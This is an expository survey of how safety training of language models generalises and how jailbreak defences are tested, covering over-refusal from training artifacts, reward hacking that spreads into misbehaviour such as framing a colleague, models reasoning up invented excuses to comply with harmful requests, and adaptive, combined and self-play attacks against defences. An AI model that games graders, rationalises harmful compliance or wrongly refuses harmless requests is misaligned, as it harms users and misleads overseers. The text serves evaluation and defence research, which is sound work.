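Post-training data, the examples that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, comes in batches, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn whatever else the prompts in a batch have in common. For example, Tulu 3's training data contains several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13. The developers presumably wanted the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse harmless questions about that phone.

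About 250 of Tulu 3's training prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, and the correct answer rejects the premise. After training, the model also rejected true premises in questions of the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues showed that the training prompts caused these false denials by retraining models with different numbers of them. The denials became rarer when they removed some of the prompts or added similar questions with true premises. In every case, the models still rejected over 90% of the false premises. This supports the earlier advice to pair harmful training prompts with harmless ones that look similar.

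Current commercial models have similar problems. An automated search found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. GPT-5.1 refused an educational question about the Holocaust. For several models, all 75 of the search's final results were mistaken refusals. Because the search ran for up to 20 rounds and kept the worst cases it found, this doesn't mean that the models refuse most harmless prompts. Rewording those prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly, so the mistakes mostly didn't depend on the exact wording.

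Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove such patterns. Murray and colleagues used copies of Tulu 3 that its developers released from each training stage, and found that later stages sometimes strengthened or weakened a pattern but generally didn't eliminate it. They traced the causes only to the supervised data, so it's unclear how often reinforcement learning creates patterns of its own.

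Researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of one of Tulu 3's training batches, without changing what the questions asked. Tulu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a Qwen model with different training data hardly changed. This method would suit jailbreak tests well. A developer could similarly rewrite the attacks in its final test suite in the style of its safety training prompts. If its model refuses many more of the rewritten attacks and another company's model doesn't, the refusals of the developer's model depend partly on that style.

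The unwanted patterns were strongest in short prompts with nothing before them, and adding earlier conversation or a long system prompt weakened them. If some refusals depend on similar cues, they might also weaken in long conversations. A suite of single short prompts would then overstate how well the model resists attacks in real use.

### Training that helps under one label and harms under another

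In the cases so far, training at worst failed to help in other settings. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which reinforcement learning in one setting ruins performance in another, even though the two settings differ only in a label.

The experiments started with Gemma 3 1B, a very small open-weight model, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with a label, either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Supervised training taught the model two ways to respond. As "Alice", it answered correctly under label A and refused under label B. As "Bob", it did the opposite. After this stage, the model chose each name about half the time.

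The team then ran reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. Over five repeats, average accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Accuracy under label B fell because the model had learned always to respond as Alice, who refuses under that label, not because it had forgotten any science. Training under label B had the opposite effect.

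A simple model explains why. Suppose a language model behaves like a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a way of responding to every possible prompt. Policy $i$ has weight $w_i$, and an adjustable number $\eta_i$ controls that weight. If $r_i$ is the policy's average reward on the training prompts and $\bar R=\sum_i w_i r_i$ is the average for the whole mixture, then reinforcement learning changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

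$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

Policies that earn more reward than average gain weight, and the others lose it. The formula includes only rewards on training prompts, so a policy's behaviour on other prompts doesn't affect how its weight changes.

Suppose that one policy refuses harmful requests everywhere and another refuses them only in chat. If all the training prompts are chats, both policies earn the highest possible reward $r^*$. Any policy that sometimes complies loses weight, but the ratio between the two refusing policies changes as

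$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2}=(w_1-w_2)(r^*-\bar R)$$

This is positive if the first policy started with more weight and some worse policy remains. Training therefore favours whichever of the two was more common at the start, even if that policy refuses only in chat. A perfect score on held-out chats would not show which policy training had favoured. Adding agent tasks to the training would distinguish them, because the two policies would then earn different rewards.

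The researchers planted the split behaviour themselves, and they say that natural failures may not resemble it. The effect also appeared in larger models and when two different sets of questions replaced the label. The experiment shows that the same training can raise the score on the training tasks and sharply lower it elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

In another version, the team labelled questions with years and planted policies that fail on later years. Training on 2025 questions fixed performance for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027. Further training on 2026 questions fixed 2026 but left 2027 as bad as before. The same could happen with jailbreak repair, where a developer who trains against each new jailbreak might fix it every time and still be no better prepared for the next one. The developer would discover this only by testing on attacks newer than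 the latest repair.

### Refusals weakened by unrelated training

Training that has nothing to do with safety can also change how safely a model behaves. The Anthropic paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with open-weight models at the UK AI Security Institute.

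Golechha and colleagues' models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but wider misbehaviour followed only some of the time. After two runs of the same recipe, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials, but only 2.5% and 3.5% of its answers to an established set of questions about values were misaligned. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became less misaligned in one of the settings. Golechha and colleagues did not have Anthropic's models or coding environments, so either could explain why their results differ from Anthropic's. The first run's Olmo model would have looked nearly harmless on the questions alone, which is a good reason for testers to include several kinds of test.

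The most direct evidence on refusals comes from training that doesn't reward cheating. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested open-weight models before and after training in reasoning on maths, science or code, using 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak applied. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before this training and to 60% to 95% afterwards. The affected models included two trained only with reinforcement learning and others trained only with supervised learning.

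The judge counted an answer as harmful if it scored 2 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, so some may have been only mildly harmful. The rise is still too large to ignore. One of the models was trained on only 1,000 examples, and a search of that data found none of the usual excuses for helping with a harmful request.

The models still recognised the requests as harmful. The three models the researchers tested on this correctly classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. But in their written reasoning, the models often invented an innocent explanation, for example that someone asking how to steal credit card details might be a security professional. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so it explains only part of the problem.

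To check whether these sentences mattered, Yong and Bach regenerated them until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. They then examined the model's internal activity associated with compliance and with recognizing a request as harmful. The original sentences shifted this activity towards compliance and towards treating the request as less harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect.

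Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 training examples brought refusals back above 95% on the safety tests, with no loss of reasoning ability. In about 37% of the safe answers, the reasoning still contained an invented excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

Repairing a model after its reasoning training can have worse side effects. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared two such repairs on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts before repair, 36.4% after one repair and 41.2% after the other. Both repaired models refused every harmful request that appeared openly in a long text, but they refused less reliably when they had to piece the request together from fragments.

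The results of a final test suite apply only to the exact model tested. If a developer later trains that model to write better code, the old results no longer apply, even if the new data is harmless. The developer has to rerun both the attacks and the matched harmless prompts after every further stage of training, including a repair. Between stages, the developer can use the held-out prompts to save fresh attacks for the model that users will get.

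## Fixed prompt suites compared with attackers who adapt

A developer can judge a finished model with a static suite, a list of attack prompts that stays the same for every model. The alternative is an adaptive attacker, a person or program that studies the model's answers and changes the attack until it works. The two methods often give very different results for the same model because they measure different things.

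### An average and a worst case

A static suite measures an average. If $h(M,x)$ is the probability that model $M$ gives a harmful answer to attack prompt $x$, the expected attack success rate on a suite of $n$ prompts is

$$A(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(M,x_i)$$

An adaptive test looks for the worst case. Let $S_a(M,r,B)$ be the probability that attacker $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $r$ within a budget $B$, such as 800 messages. Over $m$ requests, the worst case is

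$$W(M,B)=\max_{a}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_a(M,r_j,B)$$

where the maximum covers every attacker who could operate within the budget.

Suppose a suite applies 50 attack families to each of 100 requests, for a total of 5,000 prompts. Against model A, one family works on every request and the other 49 never work. Against model B, all 50 families work on the same four requests and fail on the other 96.

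| | Average over the 5,000 prompts | Requests lost to an attacker who tries every family |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 100% |
| Model B | 4% | 4% |

Model A looks safer on the static suite, but an attacker who finds the one family that works can get help with all 100 requests.

Testers can estimate the average with ordinary error bars, but they can't compute a maximum over all possible attackers. Instead they run a few attackers and take the most successful attacker's result, which is a lower bound on the worst case if the judge makes no mistakes. One reliable success therefore disproves the claim that no attack within the budget works, while a failed search supports that claim only to the extent that the search was good.

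Attackers who learn from their failures are also more likely to succeed within a given number of tries than the earlier formula for independent tries suggests. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to its target. The attacking model succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number was large.

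### What a fixed list does well

A static suite gives every model the same test, and a developer can run it again after a repair. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% with the jailbreaks. Because the requests, models and judge stayed the same, this difference measures the effect of the attacks much better than a comparison between two separate benchmarks would.

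Testing every model on the same prompts is unfair to a model that was used to create them, because an attack tends to work best on the model it was tuned on. Maple and colleagues therefore excluded models used to build the attacks, but discovered after testing that one attack had used a Qwen model that was among the eight tested. They kept both the attack and the model. They calculated that dropping the attack could lower that model's unsafe rate by at most a tenth of the gap between the measured rate and 100%.

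They also keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train on them. But the requests come from a public practice set, so a model may have seen them in training.

The average of 18.7% hides that three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, errors by the judge, and refusal of anything that looks like a jailbreak. Testing harmless requests in the same wrappers would help distinguish these explanations. The average also gives no special weight to the attack that works best on each model, which is the one a real attacker would keep using.

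### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that static tests can mislead. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of them, usually after testing with fixed lists of prompts or with automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

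Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence. The automated attackers were a model trained by reinforcement learning, a search program that kept and varied its best attempts, and a method that used the target's internal calculations. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to get a high score from the grader without achieving the attack's goal.

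Most of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The team tested only two on jailbreaks, so that evidence is narrower than the overall result, though it supports the same conclusion. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective instruction to each prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method.

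The contest also shows that a defence can greatly lower the average success rate of attacks without preventing the worst case. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, a defence called MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%, a reduction of 96%. But some attacks still worked, and a successful attacker can share the method.

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours the people because many of them worked on each scenario and the program had one run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

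Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these results. They used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so attack success rates of 71% against one filter and 98% against RPO don't show that the filter is better. They also assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, some of whom had information ordinary users wouldn't have, such as a filter's confidence score. They were testing whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take.

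### Defences trained on known attacks

Three of the defences, including Circuit Breakers, train the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will resist new ones. Safety reinforcement learning with a fixed set of jailbreaks is similar. Another of the three, StruQ, failed in every case the team tried, although in those cases the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase.

The third, MetaSecAlign, is the most informative because it is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and Nasr and colleagues tested both models. Their results include the four rates needed to support a claim of generalisation for prompt injection.

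| | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search program | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Reduction | 86% | 4% | |

The training removed most of the fixed attack's successes but almost none of the search program's, though the search program needed more queries to find attacks that succeeded.

The contrast is even starker for GPT-5 Mini, against which the fixed attack never succeeded but the search program succeeded 75% of the time. If the fixed attack covered the same 80 scenarios as the search, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 3.7%. That bound applies only to attacks written from the same template.

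### Cost to the attacker

A defence that attackers can break may still be worth having if breaking it takes more effort than most of them will spend. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should measure this effort, as computer security engineers do. If one model is jailbroken on the first try and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten tries reports a 100% attack success rate for both.

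Their alternative is to track success as the budget grows. With $N$ attack runs, the measured risk within $\lambda$ queries is

$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ succeeds within } \lambda \text{ queries}]$$

and the cost of reaching a chosen level of risk $\tau$ is

$$C_\tau=\min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge\tau\}$$

where $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average amount of computing spent per request by that point. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 gives the cost of breaking half the requests.

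One of their tests compares the original Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which the Qwen team trained for safety with reinforcement learning. Compute is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Attack | Success within ten queries, before and after training | Cost of breaking half the requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 98% → 75% | 31 → 45 |
| Disguises from the 2023 study, chosen at random | 86% → 83% | 21 → 25 |
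| Text optimised using the model's weights | 36% → 67% | not reached → 189 |

After training, the rewriting attack needed 43% more resources, the second attack hardly changed, and the third succeeded much more often. The judge was a small Llama model, so the exact rates may be off. The attack on the weights ran for only ten steps instead of the usual 500, so a longer run would probably have succeeded on more requests for both models.

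A large percentage increase in computation can still be small if the starting amount is tiny. A modern data-centre chip can do 45 trillion operations in under a second. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defence that attackers can break with a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary chips doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does.

The value of a modest increase in the number of messages an attack needs depends on how people access the model. If a company can spot and ban an account after 20 suspicious messages, a defence that raises the typical number needed from 14 to 37 would stop many attackers before they succeed. The same defence would do little for an open-weight model, which an attacker can query in private without limit. Attackers can also save effort by developing an attack on one model and using it on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attack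 text optimised on a different open model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B.

Measuring the cost of a successful attack also makes it easier to compare models when all of them can be broken. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured this cost in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* and found differences of more than a hundredfold between commercial models. Testers can report both cost and worst case by publishing the whole curve of attack success against budget, which lets readers look up the result for the attacker they worry about.

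### Combined attacks

An attacker can combine approaches. On gpt-oss-20b, Shida and colleagues measured a rise in success from 14.3% with a single approach (one of seven categories of harm) to 71.4% with their combination (five of seven). A suite that tests each approach alone can miss this weakness, so it should include combinations.

Suppose two approaches each work 10% of the time. An attacker who tries them separately succeeds 19% of the time if their results are independent. If a single prompt that combines them works 60% of the time, the model has a weakness that neither separate test revealed.

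Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, counted more than 100 million valid combinations of 67 jailbreak building blocks, far too many to test. They sampled 1,000 at random and had experts assemble another 500. They then looked for combinations that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and found some for two of the four main models. On those two, the experts' set contained about six and thirteen times as many as the random sample, although it was half the size.

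The random sample was still useful because its success rates rose and fell closely with those of the experts' combinations across the two models and five areas (a rank correlation of 0.93). It was enough to find where each model was weak, although it took the experts' combinations to show how severe those weaknesses were. A suite can use random combinations to compare models and expert ones to get closer to the worst case.

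All of these combinations count as static under FAR.AI's definition, even those that send a fixed second message after the model's reply. An attack is dynamic only if it adapts to the particular target as it searches for something that works. An attacker who can search may still jailbreak a model that resists every combination in such a suite.

### Training against an attacker that learns

One possible remedy, from research on image recognition, is to keep searching for new attacks on the current model during training. According to Nasr and colleagues, training image models on attacks prepared in advance failed against adaptive attackers. Only training with a continued search gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

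Self-play applies this idea to language models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a single model plays both attacker and defender, first rewriting a harmful or harmless request and then answering the rewritten version. A judge rewards the defender for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender fails. Both roles improve through reinforcement learning, so the training attacks change as the defender does.

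The method comes with a theorem. If the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and a plain refusal always scores zero, then every answer is safe according to the judge. The defender can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing everything. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer with a negative score, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. Real training stops short of equilibrium, and the judge can be wrong, so the theorem is a reason to try self-play but guarantees nothing about any actual model.

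Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on static benchmarks and then on three dynamic attacks. The table shows attack success before and after self-play for three Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks (static) | 86.6% → 53.9% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 74.2% → 37.2% |
| Repeated rewriting (dynamic) | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
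| Optimised prompts (dynamic) | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| Planned conversations (dynamic) | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

Attack success fell in every case, by an average of 31% across the nine dynamic results, even though the models hadn't trained with these attackers. But planned conversations still succeeded at least 62% of the time. In training, the attacker sent only one message, so long conversations were new to the defender. The conversation results are all even percentages, so the test may have used 50 requests. If it did, the 7B model's improvement amounts to four requests.

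The 14B model answered 95.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest before training and 96.3% after, so more refusals of harmless prompts don't explain the gains. The gains are also unlikely to come only from fooling the judge used in training, because other judges graded the dynamic attacks.

To test whether training against an attacker that adapts mattered, Liu and colleagues also trained the 14B model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks. This model became almost perfectly safe on its training attacks, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% after self-play. The two models did equally well on another set of public jailbreaks. The main table of dynamic attacks compares the self-play models only with the original models, so the evidence that self-play beats defender-only training comes mostly from static tests.

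Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) propose a rival method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They train the attacker and defender as two separate models, arguing that a single model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. They also argue that if the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for getting useful answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

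### Holding out attacks that a model writes

When an attacking model writes the training prompts, it can produce a new one every time. Any further prompt from the same attacker is "held out" in that it wasn't used in training, but it may use the same tricks as the prompts that were. The label means little unless the developer says whether the request, tactic, task or attacker was also new.

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic. Self-play attacks were more varied, but only as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics from a list of 35. Thousands of such prompts might contain fewer than five real families, so the developer has to sort them by tactic before holding out whole families.

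OpenAI's GPT-Red is an attacking model trained by self-play against many defenders. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, mainly to help it resist prompt injection. It then held out different things in different tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new | What was familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half | More effective attacks | The attacker | Resisted more than half, and up to 89%, across this test and the next |
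| Unused datasets and the whole area of agentic coding | The tasks | The attacker | As above |
| A fresh attempt by GPT-Red to break the finished model | Attacks adapted to this model | The attacker | Under 4% attack success |
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 contest | The attackers | Nothing obvious, but the list was fixed | No real successes |

Training on the weaker half and testing on the stronger half is a harder test than a random split, but it creates a generalisation gap before training begins, so the results need a baseline for each half. The third test is adaptive, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from the same attacker. The fourth uses independent attackers who had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. None of the four tests uses an unfamiliar attacker who can adapt to the model, which is what the model will face after release.

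The choice of attacker matters in smaller studies too. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) uses self-play to train a defender against attacks spread over several messages. On held-out prompts, attack success against a Qwen model fell from 17.0% to 7.7%, but that test paired the trained defender with the untrained attacker. The trained attacker succeeded 29.0% of the time against the untrained defender, so the 7.7% probably understates how often it would succeed against the trained one. The Qwen defender also improved by similar or larger proportions on requests from AdvBench and WildJailbreak, which suggests that its gains didn't depend on one source of requests.

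### Assembling a final suite

A good final suite needs a fixed part for comparing models and an adaptive part for finding the worst case. Before running either part, the developer should write down which judge to use, how many tries to allow and what result counts as a pass. Otherwise the developer will be tempted to choose these after seeing the scores.

For the fixed part of the test, testers should choose attack families by how they work, not by the topic of the request, since almost any attack can be used with almost any topic. Maple and colleagues sort single-message attacks into 17 mechanisms within eight categories, and their benchmark covers at least one mechanism in each category. A developer can mark which mechanisms on a list like that appeared in training and include several of the others in the suite. The suite also needs random and expert-chosen combinations of attacks, including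 some that join an approach used in training to one that was not.

The results should give the success rate for each family as well as the average. The highest rate needs checking on fresh prompts because of the winner's curse. If 20 families all have a true success rate of 5% and each is tested with 50 prompts, the highest measured rate will be about 11% on average.

Results from extreme inputs are easier to interpret if the inputs are built from ordinary ones. Testers can take an attack from the fixed suite and change one thing at a time, such as the conversation length, language, output format or available tools. If the model refuses the short version and answers the long one, length is the likely cause. A few prompts should push several of these to their limits at once, since weaknesses can combine, as attacks can.

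The adaptive part needs a budget that someone else could reproduce. It should specify:

- the number of messages per request and of separate starts;
- the computing power, money or working time available;
- whether the attacker sees only the answers, or also probabilities, weights or a filter's scores;
- how much the attacker knows about the defence.

A developer could claim, for example, that three named attacking programs were each allowed 800 messages per request, had access only to the model's answers, and succeeded on none of 100 requests. At least one of the programs should not have been used in training. The claim is narrow, but others can check it and extend it by allowing more messages.

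People should also attack the finished model, with new attempts rather than replays of old ones. The contest results suggest using a group, since even the best person who tried all 29 scenarios failed in a quarter of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling the attackers how the defence works. A model that resists attack only because the attackers don't know its design may fail as soon as the design leaks. The report on this round should give the number of people, independent starts and messages, and the time taken to find the first success.

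Every part of the suite needs matched harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested a rival training method that almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model, but also cut the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. An adaptive attacker can also search for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

Finally, the suite needs a rule for retiring prompts. As with the imitated blackmail tests, once a developer has used an attack for repair, they should replace its whole family in the final suite with a new one. They can still use the old prompts to check whether the repair lasts. Before the repair begins, someone outside the development team should run the new family on the old model, so that a difference in difficulty between the families isn't mistaken for an effect of the repair. Likewise, once a developer has trained a model on an attacking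 program's attacks, they can keep using the program to find bugs but need a different attacker for the final test.

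## Independent tests of released models

Developers can find unfamiliar attackers outside the company, where several organisations now attack released models and publish the results. These organisations can keep their prompts from the developer and run the same attacks on rival companies' models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a launch article from FAR.AI, developers had usually compared each model with the one before it. This comparison can show improvement, but not whether the model is secure.

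Some outside testers also hide who they are. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots refused at first, but the testers still obtained information they judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are far too few to give a success rate, but the companies could not give the testers special treatment.

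Outside testers usually don't know what the developer trained on. If a model resists an attack, they can't tell whether training included that attack, a variant of it or nothing like it, so they can't say which of the five levels of separation their test reached. They also get only the finished model, not a copy from before safety training, so they can't measure two of the four rates needed to support a claim of generalisation.

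### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

Companies often run their hosted models behind separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Suppose attacks on company A's model succeed 40% of the time, but a filter catches 95% of the harmful answers, so only 2% of attacks get a harmful answer to the user. Company B has no filter, and attacks on its model succeed 2% of the time. An outsider measures 2% for both companies, although only B's model has learned to refuse. The combined figure for model and filter is the right one for judging the service, but it is weak evidence of whether safety reinforcement learning generalised.

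Testers can separate a filter's effect from the model's own behavior by running the same model with and without the filter, which is possible when the weights are public. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 both on its maker's service, with the filter on, and on another company's servers, without it. The second setup also had the model's reasoning switched off, so a difference between the results could come from either change.

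The problem also affects comparisons between open and closed models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst on a tracker of how AI agents behave. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open ones itself without safety filters. This fairly represents what a determined attacker could use, but a closed model's lead may come from its filter, its training or both.

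### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan publishes reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, using 17 benchmarks its researchers wrote. It keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. It collects attacks through public contests, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. Since September 2024, it has run 19 contests and paid over $1 million in prizes.

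Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold when an attacker seeks help with chemical or biological weapons, in single messages and in longer conversations. The score is the chance of a break within one attempt. These are the results for three models from November 2026, with a last column that assumes independent attempts with equal chances:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance of a chemical break |
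|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | about 49 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | about 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | about 12 |

Neon's rate is about four times Astra's on chemical weapons and twice Astra's on biological weapons. With 1,000 independent attempts per model, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between Neon and Astra on chemical weapons, but could explain the difference between the two OpenAI models. At any of the three rates, someone who can keep trying unnoticed could eventually succeed.

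Averages of this kind also combine attackers with different success rates. One set of contest totals on the tracker covers 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model. If everyone had sent the same number of messages, the rate among those 1,179 would be nearly 11%. Break rates also vary by model, and in a contest that ended on November 27 they ranged from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

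Contest attacks are a good source for a final test suite because outsiders wrote them while adapting to real models. But if a benchmark replays them on newer models, they are no longer adaptive.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results, because it grades firms that it also wants as customers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company offers AI developers evaluations that they can cite in their model cards and a stream of attack findings to use in safety training. It has published an independence policy, and there is no evidence that a sale has changed a score.

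Because Gray Swan also offers training material, it could keep every benchmark item private and still sell a developer findings about the same attack families. If the developer trained its next model on them, the benchmark would test that model on familiar attacks in new wording. Stating beside each score whether the developer had bought such findings would let readers take this into account.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

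FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single reusable attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Timm and colleagues ran the random and expert-built combinations of known techniques on four companies' models. The table counts the combinations that met the 75% threshold in at least one area.

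| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices. For the two models that withstood the attacks, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. By the rule of three, no successes among 1,000 random combinations means that at most about 0.3% of all combinations work. With more than 100 million valid combinations, there could still be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks, although finding one at random would be expensive.

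To save money, the team tested the combinations in three rounds. The first round tried each combination on eight requests per area and kept those that succeeded on at least four. The second tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. The third used the full set of 72. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first round, so the screening probably missed few good attacks.

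The automated grading is a bigger source of error. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer in three ways, and the team compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If those rates applied evenly, an attack with a true success rate of $\alpha$ would have a measured rate of

$$0.764\,\alpha+0.023\,(1-\alpha)$$

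This reaches 75% only when $\alpha$ is about 98%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average.

The grader probably missed borderline answers more often than blatant ones. Ten attacks passed the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3, so the threshold was reachable. Timm and colleagues say that the error rates don't change the comparison between models. But the grading check included very few successes against the two most resistant models, so it provided little data on how often the grader missed successes against them. Finding no universal jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, where the grader missed 11.4%.

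A model with no universal jailbreaks can still give harmful answers to individual requests. If each of the 1,500 combinations worked on 30% of requests, none would count as universal, yet an attacker with one request could soon find a combination that worked. Gray Swan's rate per attempt would reveal this weakness. FAR.AI's measure is better for finding attacks that people could share and reuse.

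Comparing successive versions of Grok gives a rough idea of whether improvements in one area spread to others. In the expert set, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten against Grok 4.3 to none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, the number stayed about the same or rose. This would be expected if a repair had covered only biology, though the developer may have changed its filters, its training or both.

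The leaderboard can't show whether reinforcement learning produced the strongest results, because it tested each company's safeguards together. Timm and colleagues credit those results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which include filters and monitors as well as training. All the requests were harmful, so the tests didn't penalise over-refusal. They also covered only chat.

In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on agent tasks and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop software exploits. But the model was less capable than its best US competitors. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. The damage a jailbreak could do depends on how capable the model is, as well as on how often the jailbreak succeeds.

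FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. This early disclosure helps users but makes the same attacks less useful for judging the next models. Timm and colleagues also suggest that developers could generate millions of combinations of the 67 techniques as data for building safeguards. A model trained on them might do very well on a later edition of the test that uses the same techniques. FAR.AI says it held some attacks back, and those would be a better test of generalisation.

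### Suites of old attacks

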